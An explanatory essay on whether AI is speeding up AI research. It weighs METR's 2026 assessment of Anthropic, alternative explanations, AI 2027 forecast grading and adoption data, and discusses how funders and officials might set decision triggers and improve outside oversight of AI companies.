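A signpost can also become unreliable. In February, METR (2026) reported that its experiment on programmers' productivity no longer gave reliable results, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. METR thought their absence probably made the measured speed-up too small. It also could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people judging themselves accurately. When METR (2026) surveyed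 AI users in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt so far to measure whether AI is speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company, ending on 29 October, with roughly 2.5 full-time-equivalent staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models,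 mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR controlled the methods and conclusions. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. But it learned when most employees could first use each one, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from dozens of benchmarks. METR compared the rise in scores since October 2025 with the rise between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives METR's estimates as Bot Mutiny reports them.

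| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

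METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current extra speed. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use this figure in their November forecast.

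A speed-up of that size for the whole company implies a much larger one for its researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

1. Better models come from better methods and from more training compute. If compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve by more than twice as fast to double the total. If methods used to provide half of all progress, for example, they must now improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
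2. Better methods in turn come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must get the square of that increase done, or four to nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough final figure is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging, but self-reports are weak evidence and Cotra's second step is a simplification. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

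METR's readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of how quickly methods are improving, details of bottlenecks and, according to Cotra, METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause. Outsiders can therefore dispute the 1.9 figure but cannot verify the 80% figure.

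### Other explanations for the acceleration

The most serious alternative explanation is that Anthropic adopted an existing training method later than OpenAI did. Epoch AI found that progress on its own index sped up by 90% in April 2024, about when companies began building reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It also found faster progress on three of four measures, again apparently because of these models.

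Commenting on METR's study in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI and not at Anthropic. Anthropic's trend steepened in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Each company has had one such change, and nobody credited OpenAI's to AI doing research, because AI agents were too weak at the time. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training about a year later.

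Another possibility is a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit one jump, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, with no other change in the speed of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted well.

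These explanations weaken the case that AI caused the acceleration but don't rule it out. METR saw evidence that its critics did not, and it already allows that something other than AI helped start the acceleration. Reasoning training could have sped up progress in 2025, and AI research assistance could have kept it fast in 2026.

Later measurements could help settle the question. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along a steeper but straight line. If AI is increasingly responsible, the line should bend upwards, and OpenAI's trend should steepen a second time as its own researchers get the same help. But one more measurement may not be enough. Lifland and colleagues tried an estimate in which AI's contribution rose from 1.2 times the old speed in May to 1.7 times in November. Another rise of the same proportion would take it to about 2.4 by May 2027, while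 a one-off change would leave it near 1.7. METR's current interval for total progress includes both numbers.

Even someone who gives AI little credit should take the acceleration seriously. Davidson divides the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion into three steps:

- more capable AI does more research work
- more research work adds to the total research effort, which also depends on computing power
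- more research effort produces more capable AI

If AI did not provide the extra effort, the same effort must have produced more progress than before, which makes the third step look stronger. Davidson also thinks a doubling of speed rules out the most pessimistic views about shortages of computing power, though a shortage could still slow research later.

### How close has reality been to *AI 2027*?

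A detailed scenario contains many signposts that forecasters can score afterwards. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75% in a July update.

| Quantity | Prediction in *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
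| OpenAI's yearly revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising through 2025 | By the end of 2025, about where the scenario had begun |
| Largest training run | Steady growth | Probably nothing larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |

In the scenario, AI went from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030 for the 65% pace.

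AI's contribution to research speed is the quantity that matters most for takeoff. In February it was behind *AI 2027*, but by November Lifland and colleagues had concluded from METR's study that it was five months ahead. They also used several simple extrapolations to estimate when AI could replace the best human researchers. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement suggested this would happen by the end of 2027, as did extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. Extending employees' own estimates of their speed-up suggested mid-2028. These results agree partly because most of them use the same company's data, so they are much weaker evidence than several independent forecasts would be.

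An average across many predictions can hide all this. A funder who had treated the 65% figure as a general measure of the scenario's accuracy would have been poorly prepared nine months later. Revenue and valuations reflect how customers and investors see AI, but they have little to do with whether AI is speeding up its own development. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd makes a similar point about Anthropic's rapid sales growth, which may slow to the industry's rate now that the company has caught up with OpenAI.

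### How research can speed up while adoption stays slow

Workplace data look much closer to the normal technology view. Wolf Street's *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall* (2026) describes a July 2026 Google report that found some use of AI in over 68% of occupations, which account for about 88% of American jobs. But in the median occupation that used AI, people used it for only 21% of tasks. Just 3% of occupations, including software testers and human resources specialists, used it for more than three quarters of tasks. Most people used AI to help with tasks rather than to take them over.

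This is consistent with METR's finding because the two sets of figures describe different groups of people. An AI company employs a few thousand enthusiasts who get the best models first, can test the models' output quickly and don't need permission to change how they work. A hospital has to train staff, connect old computer systems and decide who is liable for mistakes. Even a software company may write code much faster without releasing many more products if reviewers can't keep up. Profits may not rise either, since competition can force companies to pass the savings on to customers.

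Slow adoption today is also poor evidence against a fast takeoff, because both camps expected shallow use at this stage. *AI 2027* predicted that the personal assistants of mid-2025 would struggle to find widespread use while specialised agents changed programming and research, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that prediction as correct. Faster research doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor either, since they say society will adopt AI slowly however quickly the methods improve.

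It takes measurements of both research and adoption to tell the possibilities apart. The entries below are rough predictions for the next few years.

| Measurement | Fast takeoff that soon transforms the economy | Fast takeoff with slow adoption | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI progress inside companies | Keeps increasing | Keeps increasing | Levels off or falls back |
| People's part in AI research | Almost none | Almost none | They still choose and check most experiments |
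| Share of job tasks done with AI | Low, then a jump in many occupations at once | Rises slowly, fastest where mistakes are cheap | Rises slowly |
| Software releases and profits outside the AI industry | A sudden surge | Gradual growth | Gradual growth |
| New drugs, materials and robots in use | Decades of progress within a few years | Held back by trials and regulation | Steady growth |

The signs in the upper two rows would distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one, and they should change first. The lower three would show whether a superintelligence could bypass slow institutions, which is the two camps' main disagreement. But those signs may not change until it is too late to prepare. In the meantime, officials could watch lightly regulated office work, where institutions do the least to slow adoption. If AI took over AI research and people in those offices still used it for only a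 fifth of their tasks a year later, Narayanan and Kapoor's view of adoption would look much stronger.

### What one signpost is worth to a funder

In the funding example, the probabilities were 40% for a fast takeoff and 30% each for a medium and a slow one. Suppose the funder then observes a sign that is three times as likely in a fast takeoff as in either of the others. The odds of a fast takeoff triple from 2:3 to 2:1, so its probability rises from 40% to about 67%. The other two fall to about 17% each.

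- Fast-takeoff bet: 0.667 × 10 + 0.167 × 2 = 7.0
- Slow-takeoff bet: 0.167 × 5 + 0.167 × 9 = 2.3
- Robust work: 5

The funder should therefore move from robust work to the fast bet. The fast bet becomes the best choice once a fast takeoff is more than 44% likely, and a much weaker sign, only 1.2 times as likely in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, would have brought the funder to that point. A funder who initially thought a fast takeoff was 10% likely would reach only 25% after the stronger sign and should still choose the slow bet.

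The absence of a sign is informative too. Suppose the sign has a 60% chance of appearing by a certain date in a fast takeoff and a 20% chance otherwise. If the date passes without it, the probability of a fast takeoff drops from 40% to 25%, and the slow bet narrowly becomes the best choice, with an expected value of 5.25. Before the date, the funder has a 36% chance of seeing the sign. Waiting for the result before choosing therefore has an expected value of 0.36 × 7 + 0.64 × 5.25, or about 5.9. That is 0.9 more than choosing robust work at once, provided the delay doesn't reduce the work's value.

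How much METR's study should change someone's view depends on how much more likely its finding is in one scenario than in the other, not on how much it surprised forecasters. If so much acceleration by November had a 4% chance in a fast takeoff and a 1% chance in a slow one, the finding should quadruple the odds of a fast takeoff. If late adoption of reasoning training explains the acceleration, the finding would be about as likely in either scenario and should barely change the odds. For someone who takes both explanations seriously, raising the odds by a factor of two or three seems reasonable.

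People can easily count the same evidence twice. If the funder treats METR's study and a forecast based on it as two separate signs, each three times as likely in a fast takeoff, the estimated probability of a fast takeoff rises to 86%. The second increase is unjustified because the forecast is based on the same evidence.

### Choosing a trigger

A trigger is a signpost value at which a stated change of plan follows. It spares people from having to argue about the response in the middle of a crisis, but it will sometimes go off when nothing is wrong. Planners can decide how sure they need to be by comparing the two possible mistakes:

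act if probability > loss from a false alarm ÷ (loss from a false alarm + gain if the alarm is real)

In the funding example, switching from robust work to the fast bet gains 5 if the takeoff is fast and loses 4 on average if it isn't. The funder should therefore switch if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 4 ÷ (4 + 5), or 44%, the threshold found earlier. If writing an emergency plan gains 9 in a real emergency and loses 1 if no emergency occurs, a 10% chance of an emergency is enough to justify writing it. A compulsory slowdown that would do as much harm in a false alarm as good in a real emergency is justified only if the chance of a real emergency is above 50%.

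Different policies should therefore have different triggers. METR's study is already strong enough to justify drafting emergency rules, hiring auditors and asking other companies for the same data. It gives much weaker support for a lasting restriction on AI development, especially while the range of estimates still includes 1.1. Officials could now set a date for a second measurement and agree on what result would justify stronger action.

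### Anthropic's own trigger

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a certain action if a certain condition occurs. AI companies have made several about dangerous abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for research speed. As Cotra explains, the July 2026 version treats AI as having dramatically accelerated progress only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from automation, rather than from growth in computing power or other resources.

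The condition is unusually precise, yet informed people disagree about whether Anthropic has met it.

| When in 2026 | Who | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, in public | AI made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August, in a private version | Anthropic | Best estimate just below 2, though more than 2 was plausible |
| Early November | Anthropic, in a filing for investors | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
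| 5 November | METR | Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold with its July models |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already |

According to Brinsa's comparison of the two August versions, METR used figures in the private one to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the dispute is about a warning rather than a disaster that the company overlooked.

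The rule doesn't specify whether the central estimate or the upper end of the interval has to reach 2, so an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 could count either way. The result also depends on which earlier period is used for the fastest sustained rate. Anthropic makes these choices itself and has reasons to lean either way, because meeting a safety threshold is awkward but rapid progress attracts investors.

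Commitments of this kind would work better if they specified the measurement, the earlier period for comparison, which part of the interval counts, who decides and the deadline for acting. They should also specify what happens when the evidence is missing, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid a trigger is to stop measuring. For responses that take little effort, such as a briefing for officials or another outside review, a company that withholds the data could be treated as having crossed the threshold.

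### Dependence on the companies' data

Nearly all the best signs of a fast takeoff are inside AI companies, but outsiders can watch a few substitutes. Todd suggests watching the price of computing power, which should rise if better methods increase the value of chips faster than factories can increase the supply. Prices are public and hard for one company to manipulate, but demand from ordinary customers could also raise them.

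Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers three measures: how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and check such figures. It would be a large improvement if other companies did the same. The third measure needs checking most because, according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned METR review of how it split computing power between safety and making its models more capable. It dropped the review halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion.

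Outside review has been useful even when companies set the terms. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly designed staff survey. But evaluators who depend on a company's invitation have a reason to soften their criticism. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access, and disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work.

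Speed is another limitation. METR published its findings twelve weeks after starting work, almost a quarter of a takeoff that lasts a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Evaluators could save time by staying inside the companies permanently and repeating the same measurements every month.

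Governments can compel companies to disclose evidence that evaluators can only request. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants members of Congress to read METR's full report. A committee could review the redacted evidence in private and ask METR's staff how they arrived at the 80% figure, without revealing the details to rival developers. It would also need the same figures from OpenAI and Google, since a study of one company can't show whether the whole industry is speeding up.
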